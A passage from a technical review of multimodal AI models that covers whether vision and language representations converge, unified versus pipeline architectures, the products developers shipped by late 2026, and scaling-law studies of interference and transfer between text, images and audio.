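Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the comparison of nearest neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, and in a set that small, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, their nearest neighbours might differ even though both are reasonable matches. A vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one that names the same make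 of car.

Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million pairs and kept $k$ at 10. The score, which is the share of nearest neighbours in common, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the measure alone does not explain the drop. When the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the set, agreement between text and images stayed stable as the set grew. Gröger and colleagues also found agreement in neighbourhoods of roughly that size. On this evidence, vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

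Better captions increase agreement between vision and language models up to a point. On a set of labelled photographs, gains levelled off once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models then agreed 83–92% as much as two vision models did on a measure dominated by the broad layout of the items, but only 51–58% as much on a measure that ranks all the distances between them.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models come closer to vision models as they get stronger. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer come closer to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rise. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, although agreement across modalities remains well below agreement within one. *Seeing Through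 Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found signs of finer agreement, since pictures that people preferred as matches for a caption were closer to the caption's vector in a language model than the pictures they rejected.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) take the most pessimistic view. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, they argue that no linear map can fully align vision and language representations, that the mismatch comes from the data, and that larger models will not remove it. They found that combined models made fewer errors when their vision and language parts were better aligned. These findings need not contradict the earlier success with a single linear projection, since a projection can be good enough for captions and still fail on finer distinctions.

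The strong form of the hypothesis now looks doubtful, but the weaker claim, that models of different modalities share broad categories, has held up. Sharing only broad categories makes it harder to join separate models easily. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), which looks for practical ways to align independently trained models, gives the example of a brown dog chasing a red ball and the same dog chasing a blue one. Broad agreement is enough to identify the dog, but an assistant often has to identify the ball's colour too. The evidence is less informative about a fully shared network, because most of these comparisons involve models trained separately, and joint training may lead a network to organise its representations in a way that neither modality would produce alone.

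### Parts that can be changed

The argument for separate specialists can be pieced together from engineering choices that companies have described. A developer can tune each component for its own job, run only the components a request needs, replace one without retraining the rest, and inspect what passes between them.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Omni report* describes a late-fusion model rather than a pipeline, but the model still shows how much extra memory a combined system can need for a single task. NVIDIA joined an existing vision encoder and an existing audio encoder to a language model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. The audio encoder comes from the company's Parakeet speech recogniser, which has about 0.6 billion weights. A hospital that only wants to transcribe dictation can run the recogniser by itself. The combined model would need roughly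 fifty times as much memory for its weights, most of which were trained for tasks the hospital doesn't need.

If the parts pass text to each other, the hospital can replace one speech recogniser with another without changing the language model that reads the transcript. It can also read, store and filter the transcript. The Qwen team kept text between Qwen3-Omni's Thinker and Talker partly so that a safety filter could intervene there. Passing vectors between components, as Nemotron does, loses less information, but people can't read the vectors, and a new encoder needs a new adapter and probably some retraining.

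Supporters of pipelines say a developer can address Reka's complaint about narrow requests by sending each specialist the whole conversation. Every specialist then has to process it again, which adds cost and delay. Sending the whole conversation also doesn't help with information that text can't carry, such as the stress on "members" in the Siân's Bikes recording.

Even companies that favour unified models also use specialist ones. MPost's *Luma Rolls Out Uni-1, Its First Model Integrating Reasoning And Image Generation* reports that the video company Luma built Uni-1 to solve problems that "segmented pipelines cannot". Luma's agents, which build on Uni-1, also work with Google's Veo 3 for video and ElevenLabs' tools for voices. This lets customers use the best available voice model without waiting for Luma to train one.

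### Letting the network divide itself

Supporters of partial sharing accept that modalities should use one backbone but doubt that they all need the same weights. Tong and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. When they gave each modality its own feed-forward networks, perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and the score for matching images to prompts rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.47.

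Such a split gives text and images equal shares of the feed-forward capacity, which may not be the right proportion. Tong and colleagues argue that nobody knows the right proportion in advance, so the network should learn it. They replaced the fixed split in their SigLIP 2 version with a mixture of experts. Perplexity dropped from 15.06 to 12.49, and the image score rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The new version also beat a Mixture-of-Transformers. They compare this to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that methods that learn from data usually beat hand-designed ones.

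The comparison kept computation the same but not the number of weights. The mixture-of-experts model that Tong and colleagues examined most closely has 13.5 billion weights, against 2.3 billion for the version with the fixed split, so some of the improvement may come from the extra capacity rather than from how the network divides it between modalities. A smaller experiment, with 256 experts in every version, isolated the effect of reserved capacity. Always using one expert for text and one for images lowered perplexity only from 14.80 to 14.79 and raised a test score for image generation from 0.360 to 0.367.

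Most experts came to specialise in text, especially in the early layers, while later layers had more experts for images or for both. Generating images and understanding them used almost the same experts, with correlations of at least 0.90 in every layer. Rho-1 and SenseTime's models instead separate understanding from generation. Tong and colleagues prefer learned experts to a Mixture-of-Transformers only for networks trained from scratch, and they note that a Mixture-of-Transformers has worked well when developers adapt an existing language model.

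### What would change people's minds

The three positions differ over interference between modalities, the carry-over of skills, cost, and control over the parts.

SenseTime reports "minimal conflict" between reading and drawing images, but its model keeps separate weights for the two jobs, so the result supports partial sharing at least as much as full sharing. A better test would compare fully and partly shared networks at several sizes, with the same total number of weights, computation and data. If the fully shared network caught up as the models grew, there would be little reason to reserve capacity for each modality. If the gap widened, advocates of full sharing would struggle to explain it.

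The case for specialists depends most on how much skills carry over between modalities, because a specialist can't benefit from data it never receives. Suppose training on video made a network better at reasoning or programming than text-only training on the same budget. No pipeline of separately trained models could reproduce that gain, and its supporters could argue only for its price and convenience. If skills mostly didn't carry over, Reka's remaining argument would be about handoffs, and passing vectors as well as text between the models might address much of it.

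The cost comparison depends on what people ask for. A service that mainly transcribes speech doesn't need a network that can generate images, but one whose users move between text, images and video in every conversation might save money by processing the context once. Reka should reconsider if a pipeline with access to the full conversation could edit the lighthouse video as well, as quickly and as cheaply as Rho-1. Supporters of pipelines should reconsider if a unified model handled ordinary traffic, including the many requests that involve only one modality, at a lower total cost than their specialist models.

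Control is harder to measure, and much of the argument about safety begins with it. A developer who retrains a fully shared network to fix its speech may change how it writes code, and so has to test both. Supporters of specialists would have fewer objections if a developer could update one modality and show that the others hadn't changed. SenseNova-U1.5's design allows this in one direction. Because its clean tokens can't attend to noisy ones, a developer who froze the understanding branch could retrain the drawing branch without affecting the model's answers about a given photograph. But retraining the understanding branch could change every picture the model draws, because the drawing branch attends to its tokens.

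## What developers have shipped

By December 2026, developers had unified their models' inputs more than their outputs. The main models sold by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accept images as well as text, and Google's also accept audio and video, but they all answer in text. Customers who want images, speech or video usually have to use a model with a different name, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether that model is also a separate network.

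### Many inputs, mostly text out

Anthropic sells the narrowest range of inputs and outputs. Its *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs and text as the output for all its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for a model from September 2026, lists the same inputs and output and marks audio and video as unsupported. OpenAI sells live conversation separately through GPT-Realtime-2, which iClarified (2026) describes as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning. Astra already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin (2026) dates to 17 November.

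A model that outputs only text can still produce pictures and sound by writing a program that generates them when run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists animations, interactive 3D worlds and educational videos with sound among the model's uses, all made in code. This method works much better for a diagram or an animated lesson than for a photograph of a face, which is very hard to specify in code.

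A model that accepts few types of input can still read images well. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Anthropic reports 73.4% for its own Fable 5.2, 72.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The gaps are small, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison. Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 44.8%, so the gain between the two Fable releases was much larger than the gaps between the three developers' models.

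Google's main models accept more types of data than they produce. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. TecAdmin reports that the newer Gemini 4 models accept the same inputs plus PDF files, and that Carbon, the most capable of them, does not generate images or audio. Gemini Decision 1 accepts text, images, audio, video and PDFs but returns only a decision, such as yes or no, a category or a mark against a rubric, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements to developers.

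The table's last column lists what each developer has said about the network behind its product. The details about Google's models come mainly from Google's changelog and from Releasebot's copy of later entries.

| Model | Accepts | Produces | One network or several, by the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Text, images | Text | Doesn't say |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-2 | Speech | Speech | A separate voice model |
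| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | Text, images | Text | Doesn't say, but sends some flagged requests to other Claude models |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | Text, images, audio, video, PDFs | Text | Doesn't say outright, but calls Gemini "natively multimodal" |
| Google Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound | Called the first version a "transformer-based model", without explaining what draws the video |
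| Google Nano Banana 2.1 | Text, images | Images | Doesn't say |
| Google Gemini 4 Live | Speech | Speech | One access point for quick replies and slower reasoning; doesn't say how many networks |
| Google Lyria 3.5 | Text, images | Music | A separate music model |
| Google Genie 4 | Text, an image, key presses | Interactive video with sound | A separate "world model" |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Omni | Text, images, sound | Text, speech | Several parts: encoders, a Thinker that writes and a Talker that speaks |
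| Sber GigaChat Omni | Text, images, audio, video | Not stated; the announced uses are all analysis | A language model with added audio and vision parts |

Alibaba also divides its range, selling Qwen4-Max under a different name from the Omni line. It released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. TecAdmin describes the model as a mixture of experts with 2.4 trillion weights, about 71 billion of them active at a time.

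### What "omni" means on a label

The three products in the table with "Omni" in their names produce different outputs. Alibaba's generates speech and Google's generates video. Sber, the Russian bank and technology company, announced GigaChat Omni in November 2026 as a model that processes text, images, audio and video together. The uses Sber describes are all forms of analysis, such as finding a moment in a recording to the nearest second, counting speakers, recognising emotion in a voice or reading a scientific diagram.

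GigaChat Omni uses late fusion. According to *«ГигаЧат» научился видеть, слышать и понимать видео одновременно* ("GigaChat has learned to see, hear and understand video at the same time"), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Sber started from its GigaChat language model and added its GigaAM audio technology, computer vision and a module that compresses video frames. Sber stresses that the model works on the original files without first turning sound into a transcript or pictures into a description. This avoids losing information in the conversion to text, but any late-fusion model can do the same.

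Sber's results suggest that late fusion can produce a competitive model. In Sber's own comparison with rivals on 21 public benchmarks, GigaChat Omni placed first or second on 17. It scored 90.4 points on Russian handwriting, against 85 for the nearest competitor, and came first on three of five tests of audio understanding. The training data included a lot of Russian material, which may explain the handwriting result better than the architecture does.

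### Google's two ranges

Google has gone furthest in marketing unified models, and it has also kept the largest set of specialist models. *Introducing Gemini Omni*, its launch post from May 2026, presented a model that can "create anything from any input — starting with video" and promised image and audio output "in time". Six months later, Google DeepMind's user guide *Creating your prompts* used almost the same slogan, but Omni was still a video generator.

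Omni can combine different kinds of input in one video. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the user supplies a video of an apartment block and asks for the lights to come on in time with the music. In another, a character from a still picture performs the movements and dialogue of a person in a video. Users can also revise a clip step by step in conversation. The first public version for developers, released in June, made clips of 3 to 10 seconds. Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November, can make up to 15 seconds of video at once and extend a clip to 30 seconds.

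Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Omni Flash*, published on 19 May 2026, leaves Omni's architecture unclear. It states that Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". This could mean one network trained to do the work of both, or a Gemini model that passes vectors to a video generator descended from Veo. The architecture entry describes a transformer-based model with "native multimodal support" for text, vision, video and audio inputs, but doesn't explain how the model produces outputs. That description could fit a Mixture-of-Transformers, a shared backbone with a diffusion loss, or a pair of connected models.

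Omni probably has abilities that customers can't buy. Google DeepMind says in the card that Omni can change what people say in a video, and that the company has restricted this ability while it works out how to offer it safely. It also promises test results for image generation, although the only output listed in the card is video with sound. GPT-4o's image generator also reached the public well after the model itself. The absence of an output from a product page is therefore weak evidence that a network can't produce it.

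Meanwhile, Google still develops separate models. In mid-2026, the menu on Google DeepMind's site listed Veo for video, Imagen for pictures and Lyria for music under "Specialized models", and Genie, which generates worlds a user can move around in, under "World models". By late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed Omni, Nano Banana and the speech models in the Gemini family, and Veo, Lyria and Imagen in a separate group. Lyria 3.5 became generally available on 3 September that year, and Genie 4 on 19 November.

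Veo's position looks weaker. The newest Veo card in that list dates from April 2026, the month before Google announced Omni, and Omni has had two more releases since its preview. Google may be moving video generation into Omni while keeping music and interactive worlds separate. But it hasn't announced the end of Veo, and a seven-month gap between cards could have other causes.

Google also supplies models for the pipelines that Omni and the Live models might seem to make unnecessary. On 22 September it released Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, which reads text aloud, and recommended it for "real-time voice agent cascades" ("cascade" is another word for a pipeline). It had released a dedicated music generator three weeks earlier, and two dedicated transcription models a week before that.

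### What a name can hide

One product name can cover several networks. When a user chooses Fable 5.2, Anthropic's safeguards send many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. OpenAI's current voice mode similarly hands harder questions to another model. TecAdmin reports that two product names, Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards.

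A model name can also keep working after the developer has replaced the model behind it. From 1 December 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it scheduled a similar switch from Gemini Omni 1.1 to version 1.2 for 3 December. A customer who had tested the old model would then be using a different one without having changed any code.

A product's list of accepted files doesn't reliably show what the network receives, since software may convert a file first. Google's service for developers accepts old PowerPoint documents, for example, but converts their pages to images before the network receives them. The list can also depend on how a customer accesses the model. Google DeepMind's model card for Omni Flash includes audio among the inputs, while *Gemini Omni Flash*, Google's specification page for developers using version 1.1, lists only text, images and video.

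A model that can take video directly does not have to process all of it. On 1 September Google introduced a mode in which Gemini retrieves frames, stretches of audio or a transcript as a question requires. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long recordings. The lower cost is a reason to use text even with a natively multimodal model, but when the model works from the transcript, it loses whatever the transcript leaves out, as a pipeline does.

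Prices are only weak evidence of whether Omni 1.2 and Genie 4 share a video tokenizer. Releasebot lists Omni 1.2's output at $12 per million video tokens, and the Belarusian news site kv.by reports $0.07 per second at standard resolution, which implies about 5,800 tokens per second. Genie 4 costs $17.50 per million tokens and about $0.10 per second, which implies roughly 5,700. The two models may use the same tokenizer, but Google could equally have chosen one conversion rate for billing all its video, in which case the match would not be evidence about the networks.

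A technical report that describes how a model is laid out and trained, as Baidu's does for ERNIE 5.0, would be better evidence, as would the weights themselves. With the weights, an outsider can trace which of them process a picture and which process a sentence, or alter the ones used for one modality and measure the effect on the other. Outsiders can inspect GigaChat Omni this way because Sber has released it under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, but nobody outside Google can do the same with Gemini Omni.

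Behavioural tests can rule out some designs. If the code for Siân's Bikes changes when the speaker stresses "prices" instead of "members", the system must be passing on more than a plain transcript. But two networks that exchange vectors would pass this test as easily as one network, and failing it would prove little, because a single network with a speech tokenizer as coarse as Dynin-Omni's could also fail.

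Developers could disclose in one line what a model is built on. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash has an entry for model dependencies, which lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model's basis. The Omni Flash card has no such entry. If Google added one stating whether Omni shares weights with a Gemini text model or with Veo, customers and safety testers would know which earlier test results might still apply.

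### Specialists in the rankings

Speech recognition is the clearest recent win for a specialist model. On 1 October 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, which only turns speech into text. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, ranked it the most accurate of 38 models, with a word error rate of 2.5%. The final text arrives 0.13 seconds after the speaker stops. Transcription this fast removes much of the objection that pipelines are too slow, as OpenAI's old voice feature was.

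The ranking is weaker evidence about architecture than about products, because a model sold for a single job may come from a general one. Google describes Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, its dedicated speech recogniser, as building on Gemini's audio understanding, so a customer could call it a specialist model and a researcher could call it a unified model adapted to one task.

Griffin, a model that the San Francisco company Tavus announced on the same day, specialises in live video conversation, but it has to see, hear, speak and draw a moving face at the same time. It scored 3.83 out of 5 on NVIDIA's VideoFDB benchmark, the highest of 15 models. The next model scored 2.80, and a human reference scored 3.92. Only trusted testers can use Griffin while Tavus works on safety and on telling people that they are talking to a machine.

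Google has withdrawn its specialist image model, Imagen 4, from the service it sells to developers. It announced in June that it would shut the model down there on 17 August 2026. It has continued with Nano Banana, whose earlier versions it also named as Gemini image models, and released version 2.1 on 6 October. This was a product decision, and the announcement included no score showing that Nano Banana makes better pictures. Google also shut down Veo 2 and Veo 3.0 in the same service on 30 June, but it directed those customers to Veo 3.1, so one specialist video model replaced another.

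General models have advanced furthest in code, the modality that required no new components. In 2021, Codex was a separate OpenAI model for programming. By November 2026, Codex was also the name of a product that offers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI also sells for research and everyday work.

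## Whether training modalities together helps or harms each of them

Testing whether sharing a network makes a model better or worse at each modality requires training matched models with and without a given modality. Companies rarely publish such comparisons for the models they sell, and outsiders can't infer the answer from a product range. Research groups have published comparisons of smaller models. Three large studies from 2026 give different answers, and much of the difference comes from how each group set up its experiments.

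Training on one modality can make a model worse at another, which is called interference, or better at it, which is called transfer. The amount of either that a study finds depends on its baseline. Suppose a model trains on 100 billion tokens of text and 25 billion of images. Comparing it with a text-only model trained on the same 100 billion tokens shows whether the images harmed what the model learned from the text. Comparing it with a text-only model trained on 125 billion tokens also counts the effect of spending computation on images instead of more text.

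Researchers usually summarise such experiments in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu et al., 2023) extended the idea to pairs of modalities. As *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun et al., 2026) describes it, that law averages the losses expected for each modality alone and adds terms for their interaction. It cannot represent cases where images harm speech more than speech harms images. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini et al., 2025) studied models trained from scratch on images and text, but those models could output only text.

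### One law for text, images and sound

Khandelwal and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models in 268 runs. The models had between 457 million and 8.3 billion weights and trained on up to 150 billion tokens. They received images as Emu3.5's codes and sound as 40 tokens a second, and learned to predict the next token in every modality. Some runs used one modality, others combined two or three, and others repeated the same images or recordings up to five times.

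The starting point is the standard law for a single modality $m$:

$$L_m = E_m + A_m\,N^{-\alpha_m} + B_m\,D_m^{-\beta_m}$$

$L_m$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of weights and $D_m$ is the number of training tokens. $E_m$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, at rates set by $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$. The full law has the same three terms but replaces the real amounts of weights and data with effective amounts:

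$$L_m = E_m + A_m\left[N\,e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right]^{-\alpha_m} + B_m\left[U_m\,\phi_m(r_m)\,e^{\sum_{k \neq m} v_{k\to m}h_k}\right]^{-\beta_m}$$

The exponential next to $N$ describes competition for capacity. $h_m$ is modality $m$'s share of the training tokens, so $1-h_m$ is the share of everything else, and $c_m$ measures how strongly everything else reduces the weights available to $m$. The fitted values of $c_m$ are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for vision and −1.87 for audio. If a modality makes up 10% of the data, then $1-h_m$ is 0.9 and the effective number of weights is:

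- for text, $N \times e^{-0.46 \times 0.9} \approx 0.66N$
- for vision, $N \times e^{-0.85 \times 0.9} \approx 0.47N$
- for audio, $N \times e^{-1.87 \times 0.9} \approx 0.19N$

In such a mixture, a model with 8.3 billion weights would have about 1.5 billion effective weights for audio. The loss rises by a smaller factor than the effective size shrinks, because loss falls slowly as models grow. With the fitted exponents, the size term rises by about 15% for text and 73% for audio, and $E_m$ does not change.

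The data term has two corrections. $U_m$ is the number of different tokens in the data, $r_m$ is the number of times the model goes through them, and $\phi_m$ gives the value of those passes:

$$\phi_m(r_m) = 1 + R_m\left(1 - e^{-(r_m-1)/R_m}\right)$$

One pass over the data counts as 1, and the total for any number of passes cannot exceed $1+R_m$. For images, $R_m$ is 1.00, so a second pass is worth 63% of a pass over fresh data, a third 23% and a fifth only 3%. For sound, $R_m$ is 1.76, so repeated passes lose value slightly more slowly. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that going beyond two passes is rarely worth the computation, but their own worked example does so. For a 120-billion-weight model with a budget of 15 trillion tokens, and with all three modalities counting equally, the best mix under the law uses the available audio 5.3 times and leaves more than a third of the available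 text unused. That budget is 100 times larger than the largest used to fit the law, so the exact proportions are doubtful.

The last correction is for transfer. The coefficient $v_{k\to m}$ is positive when data from modality $k$ help the model learn more from data in modality $m$, and negative when they interfere with that learning.

| Data added to the mixture | Effect on text | Effect on vision | Effect on audio |
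|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.583 | −0.102 |
| Vision | −0.558 | – | −0.795 |
| Audio | +0.146 | +0.130 | – |

If a model is trained on a trillion tokens of text and 100 billion tokens of images, images make up one eleventh of the mixture, so the text counts for $e^{-0.558/11} \approx 0.95$ of its real amount, as if about 50 billion text tokens were missing. The two positive numbers for audio are unreliable. They varied by more than their own average when Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law without one of the model sizes, so the researchers treat audio as having no effect on the other two modalities.

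The single figure for text's effect on vision combines two opposite effects. Refitting the vision terms separately gave +0.400 for understanding images and −0.716 for generating them, so text seems to help with the first and hinder the second. Part of the benefit to understanding is unsurprising, because understanding was measured by how well the model predicted the words of a caption, and practice with text should help with that whatever the image shows.

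The evidence that modalities compete for capacity is stronger than the evidence for these transfer figures. Removing the capacity correction raised the law's average error by 38%. Removing all six transfer coefficients left the average error about the same and raised only the worst single error, from 2.16% to 2.61%. The estimate of how images affect text ranged from −0.04 to −0.58, depending on which model sizes were included in the fit. In a mixture of two modalities, the capacity and transfer corrections depend on the same share of the data, so the fit can separate them only through small differences in how loss responds to model size and to data.

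The law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6% on three runs that were not used to fit it. The exception matters to developers who add modalities to an existing language model. Khandelwal and colleagues took a model trained on text alone and continued training it on 10 billion tokens of text, 20 billion of images and 20 billion of audio. Its text loss jumped and finished at 2.78, compared with a predicted 2.60. When text made up 40 billion of the 50 billion new tokens, the loss finished at 2.59, close to the predicted 2.56. The researchers expect that longer training would have closed the gap in the first case, but they did not test this.

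### Captions may do more harm than pictures

Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. On held-out web text, the model trained with uncaptioned video had slightly better perplexity than the text-only model. Adding captioned photographs from the web gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures. On a second collection of text, less similar to the training data, every mixed model did slightly worse than the text-only one.

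Video did no harm, though it should have if pictures competed with text for room in the network. Tong and colleagues suspect the harm came from the image captions, which are written in a different style from ordinary web text and so pull the model's language away from it. They compared three sets of captions, and the two that differed more from ordinary text, machine-written captions and captions from a stock-photo library, also raised perplexity more. Three sets are too few to establish the cause, but the explanation fits the video result.

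Training on other modalities can also improve how well a model handles images. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. They trained others on only 20 billion tokens of such questions, plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text. All the mixed models answered visual questions better than the specialised one, even the model whose extra data contained no pictures. Longer training can't explain the difference, since every model trained on the same total number of tokens. But if the specialised model went through the same questions many times, it may have done worse partly because repeated data help so little.

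Results were similar for navigation, where a model learned to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data helped more than adding another 50 billion of navigation data. When Tong and colleagues varied the share of navigation data within a fixed budget, 1% was enough for competitive results.

### The cost in computation

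*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, a July 2026 paper by Wu, Wu and colleagues from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, estimates what a model needs to keep its text ability when images are added to its training, which neither study above does directly. They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, with between 71 million and 3 billion weights active for each token. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text, and some on an additional 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. A single layer turned squares of 32 by 32 pixels into vectors, with no pretrained encoder. The loss counted only text tokens, as Gato's did for its images and captions, so the models learned to interpret images but not to generate them.

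Wu and colleagues fitted curves of text loss against computation for each mixture:

$$L_{\text{text}}(C; r) = E + \left(\frac{C_c(r)}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on text, and $r$ is the number of multimodal tokens per text token. $E$ and $\beta$ are the same for all mixtures, so the images affect the loss only through $C_c(r)$. If adding images to the mixture lowers $C_c$ by 5%, the model needs 5% less computation on text to reach the same loss.

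That is roughly what happened at a ratio of 0.1, where the model needed 95.2% as much text computation as the text-only model to match its loss. Processing the multimodal tokens multiplied the total by 1.1, so the model needed 4.7% more computation in all ($1.1 \times 0.952 \approx 1.047$).

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra computation if the amount of text stays the same | Extra computation needed to match the text-only loss |
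|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16.9% |

A developer recovers roughly half the cost of the added tokens, because they partly substitute for text. If the rule held for much larger models, adding images at a ratio of 0.1 would raise the cost of a $100 million text-only training run to about $105 million, and the resulting model could also read images. The estimate assumes that the developer can choose the best model size for each mixture. Keeping the size fixed might cost more.

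In an October follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, the same group (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the images themselves affect how well a model predicts ordinary text. They trained pairs of models on identical data, except that in one model of each pair a blank filler replaced every piece of every image. The captions, the order of the data and the length of the sequences stayed the same. The loss on plain text differed by 0.006% on average and by no more than 0.13% at any point, so the images neither helped nor harmed the prediction of ordinary text. The saving in the July study probably came from the words around the images, and the disadvantage came from the computation used on image tokens.

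Models given the blanks instead of pictures were worse at predicting the text that went with images. This disadvantage grew from about 3% to 8% over the range of computation tested, increasing by roughly a fifth with each doubling of computation. This is evidence that models get better at using pictures as they grow, at least up to 3 billion active weights.

### Code and spatial reasoning

An average over all text could hide damage to a skill such as programming. Khandelwal and colleagues included code as 10% of their text but treated all text as one modality, and Tong and colleagues judged text by perplexity. The best figures on code therefore come from Wu and colleagues' July study. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems, and the score is the percentage of problems that the model's first program solves. SpatialEval consists of questions about mazes and maps, described here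 entirely in words. Each cell gives the text-only model's score, then the score of the model trained at a ratio of 0.3.

| Active weights | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | SpatialEval (text questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 4.9 → 4.9 | 11.6 → 7.9 | 28.2 → 27.9 |
| 128 million | 7.9 → 7.9 | 16.7 → 13.2 | 27.9 → 30.2 |
| 340 million | 15.2 → 12.2 | 28.3 → 26.5 | 26.4 → 32.4 |
| 590 million | 15.2 → 16.5 | 35.2 → 31.0 | 29.9 → 38.9 |
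| 874 million | 18.9 → 15.9 | 39.7 → 37.6 | 32.7 → 33.1 |
| 3 billion | 20.7 → 21.3 | 48.7 → 54.2 | 36.0 → 41.4 |

On MBPP+, the five smaller models all lost about 2 to 4 points when they also trained on images, while the largest gained 5.5. This looks like competition for capacity that disappears once a model is big enough, although about half of the largest model's gain reflects an unlucky final measurement. Its text-only version scored 51.6 after 225 billion tokens, then dropped to 48.7 by the end of training. On HumanEval+, the four largest models, one for each ratio from 0 to 0.3, solved between 32 and 35 of the 164 problems. The data give no good reason to expect images to either damage or improve a large model's programming.

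The evidence that training modalities together helps is stronger for spatial reasoning. Adding images to training raised scores on text-only spatial questions at every model size except the smallest. Wu and colleagues report that the advantage grows with model size on two of the test's tasks, maze navigation and map reasoning. Gains on the whole test are less regular, with 9 points at 590 million weights and almost none at 874 million. The mixed models saw as much text as the text-only models, plus the images, so they also had 30% more training.

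That objection doesn't apply to the October experiment, because the models with blanks had just as much training. Wu and colleagues found that the largest model's most lasting advantages from real images were in locating things, finding routes and planning in steps, all from written descriptions. The advantage was less consistent for geometry and everyday physics.

### How architecture changes the competition

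If modalities compete for weights, a developer can give each one separate weights or add more weights overall. Tong and colleagues compared the main options using the same data, number of tokens and computation. Lower perplexity is better, and the image score measures how well generated pictures match detailed prompts.

| Design | Image encoder | Perplexity | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights shared | VAE | 15.93 | 0.45 |
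| Separate feed-forward weights for text and images | VAE | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| Separate feed-forward weights for text and images | SigLIP 2 | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture-of-Transformers | SigLIP 2 | Worse than mixture of experts | Worse than mixture of experts |
| Mixture of experts | SigLIP 2 | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Separating the feed-forward weights helped both modalities, as one would expect if text and images had been competing for them. But the mixture of experts also had far more weights in total. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues kept 16 experts active for each token and raised the total from 32 to 1,008, and performance on both text and images kept improving. Extra weights therefore help even without extra computation per token, whether or not they reduce interference.

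Dividing the same weights among more, smaller experts improved both modalities at first. Image performance stopped improving once each expert was a quarter as wide as an ordinary feed-forward layer, while text performance kept improving until each was a sixteenth as wide. A design with a few large experts may therefore suit images better than text.

With a good encoder, a jointly trained model can perform about as well as single-modality models of the same type. With $10^{21}$ operations of training compute, Tong and colleagues' joint model without mixture of experts reached a perplexity of 13.3 (lower is better), against 13.6 for a text-only model. Its image score was 0.622, against 0.598 for a model trained only to generate images. Among mixture-of-experts models, the joint one was slightly worse on text, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0, and slightly better on a measure of image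 quality.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Khandelwal and colleagues write that text and vision interfere with each other, while Tong and colleagues call competition between modalities "largely solvable". Their results on text differ less than their conclusions do. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' scaling law, training on half text and half images increases the parts of the text loss that depend on model size and data by 8–10%. For a model with a text loss of about 2.4, of which 1.9 would remain with unlimited weights and data, this adds 0.04 to 0.05 to the loss, or about 4–5% to perplexity. Tong and colleagues' joint mixture-of-experts model was 2.5% worse on text than its text-only counterpart.

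Some of the remaining difference may come from captions. All of Khandelwal and colleagues' images had captions, so their law can't separate the effects of the two, and any harm from captions would appear as harm from vision. Tong and colleagues' best result for text came from video without captions. Their standard model also gives text and images separate feed-forward weights, which reduces competition between the two from the start.

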